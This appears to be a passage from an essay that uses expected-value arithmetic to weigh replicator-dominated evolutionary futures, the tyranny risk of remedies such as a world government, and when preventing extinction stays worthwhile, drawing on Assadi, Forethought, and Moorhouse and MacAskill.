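Assadi uses the three safeguards to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. He multiplies the probability of no world government by the probability of no strong coordination given no world government, and then by the probability of no strong defensive advantage given neither of the others. If these are 60%, 60% and 70%, the bound is about 25%. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity will go extinct or lose control to AI first, the bound falls to about 20%. For the original bound to be below 1%, three equally likely safeguards would each need a probability of nearly 80%.

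The calculation gives a lower bound because a world government might do nothing about competition, or might collapse after a million years and leave most of the future to its competing successors. It also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if none of the safeguards is in place. Forethought finds it hard to believe that evolution would force civilisation into a single form, because future people will probably understand the forces involved and could coordinate against them. But the probability that they would manage to coordinate is one of the inputs to Assadi's formula.

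The bound covers every evolutionary future, with or without pure replicators. If a quarter of these futures ended in replicator dominance, a 20% chance of an evolutionary future would mean a 5% chance of a replicator future.

### When a remedy is worth the risk of tyranny

A singleton would have no rivals, which could let it protect eudaemonic agents but would also protect a tyrant. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its subjects and rulers could not see a better way of life in another country, and its rulers could stay in power simply by avoiding change.

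Suppose a remedy reduces the probability of a replicator future by p and increases the probability of lasting tyranny by q, with an ordinary chosen future making up the difference. It gains p × (m − r) and loses q × (m − t). It therefore pays if

p/q > (m − t)/(m − r)

With m at 0.3, the remedy has to achieve at least these ratios of p to q:

| Value of tyranny (t) | r = 0.1 | r = 0 | r = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
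| 0.1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| −0.1 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.6 |

If tyranny is worth −0.1 and a replicator future 0.1, the remedy must remove two percentage points of replicator risk for every point of tyranny risk it adds to be worthwhile. If a replicator future is worth −0.2, the remedy is worthwhile even if it adds slightly more tyranny risk than the replicator risk it removes.

This ratio shows whether a remedy is better than nothing, but not which remedy is best. Suppose a world government would cut replicator risk by 10 percentage points and add 4 points of tyranny risk, while a treaty would cut replicator risk by 5 points and add 1 point of tyranny risk. The treaty has the better ratio. If t is −0.1 and r is 0.1, it also has the larger gain, 0.006 against 0.004 for the world government. But if the replicators suffer and r is −0.2, the world government gains 0.034 and the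 treaty only 0.021. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government.

A remedy might also make the ordinary future worse. Forethought imagines a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons but reduces the value of civilisation by 5% forever, through less diversity and more authoritarian control. The net loss is about four times the benefit of the extra safety. A similar reduction would more than cancel the world government's gain in the first example above. Suppose replicators initially had a 30% chance of taking over, with r at 0.1 and an ordinary future otherwise. The expected value would be 0.24. The world government would raise it to 0.244, but if m also fell by 5%, from 0.3 to 0.285, the expected value would be only about 0.233.

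### When preventing extinction stops paying

If survival leads to either a replicator future or an ordinary chosen one, at even odds, its expected value is (r + 0.3)/2. Preventing extinction is therefore worthwhile unless r is below −0.3. The threshold is −0.9 if replicators have a 25% chance of taking over, −0.1 at 75% and about −0.03 at 90%.

Even when survival is worth having, making a replicator future less likely may be more valuable than making extinction less likely. With even odds and r at 0, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains 0.0015. If extinction is otherwise very unlikely, moving one percentage point from the replicator future to the ordinary one gains about 0.003, twice as much. The two gains are roughly equal if r is 0.1, but the second is ten times as large if r is −0.2. These comparisons assume equal changes in probability, but one change might take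 far more effort than the other.

Some moral views produce much more extreme results. On one such view, the value of good things levels off at about that of a common-sense utopia, while the badness of suffering keeps adding up without limit. Forethought calculates that survival would then have negative expected value if the chance of a future that devoted all accessible resources to misery were more than about one in 10²². Forethought considers this a serious problem for such views. People who give overwhelming priority to preventing suffering might accept that conclusion, but they would still need to consider how their actions could affect that suffering.

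A negative expected value would not justify trying to cause extinction. Killing people is wrong on most moral views, and a failed attempt could leave survivors in a more violent world and less able to cooperate. Nobody knows r well enough to act irreversibly on an estimate of it. People who thought r was very low could instead work to make a replicator future less likely or to reduce the suffering in it, and they could cooperate on this with people who wanted humanity to survive.

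### Which inputs are least known

The effects of a remedy, p and q, are probably the hardest numbers to estimate. There has never been a world government, so we have no record of how often one turns into a tyranny or how long it lasts. Assadi also notes that if competition shapes history more than decisions do, we should doubt that we can prevent value erosion by deciding to.

The value of r is nearly as uncertain, and even its sign is unknown. The value of m is uncertain too. With r at 0 and t at −0.1, lowering m from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the required ratio from 1.33 to 1.67. If m were only 0.01, the ratio would be 11, because replicators would destroy only 0.01 of value while a tyrant would destroy 0.11.

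Someone unsure which moral view is right can't simply average the values either. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three views that all put extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third. With equal weights, its average value is about −3,300, so the third view almost completely determines the answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that using a method that gives the views different amounts of influence can change which option looks best. Two people could therefore agree about what replicators would be like, how likely they were and how much credence each moral view deserved, but still disagree about how much risk of tyranny to accept.
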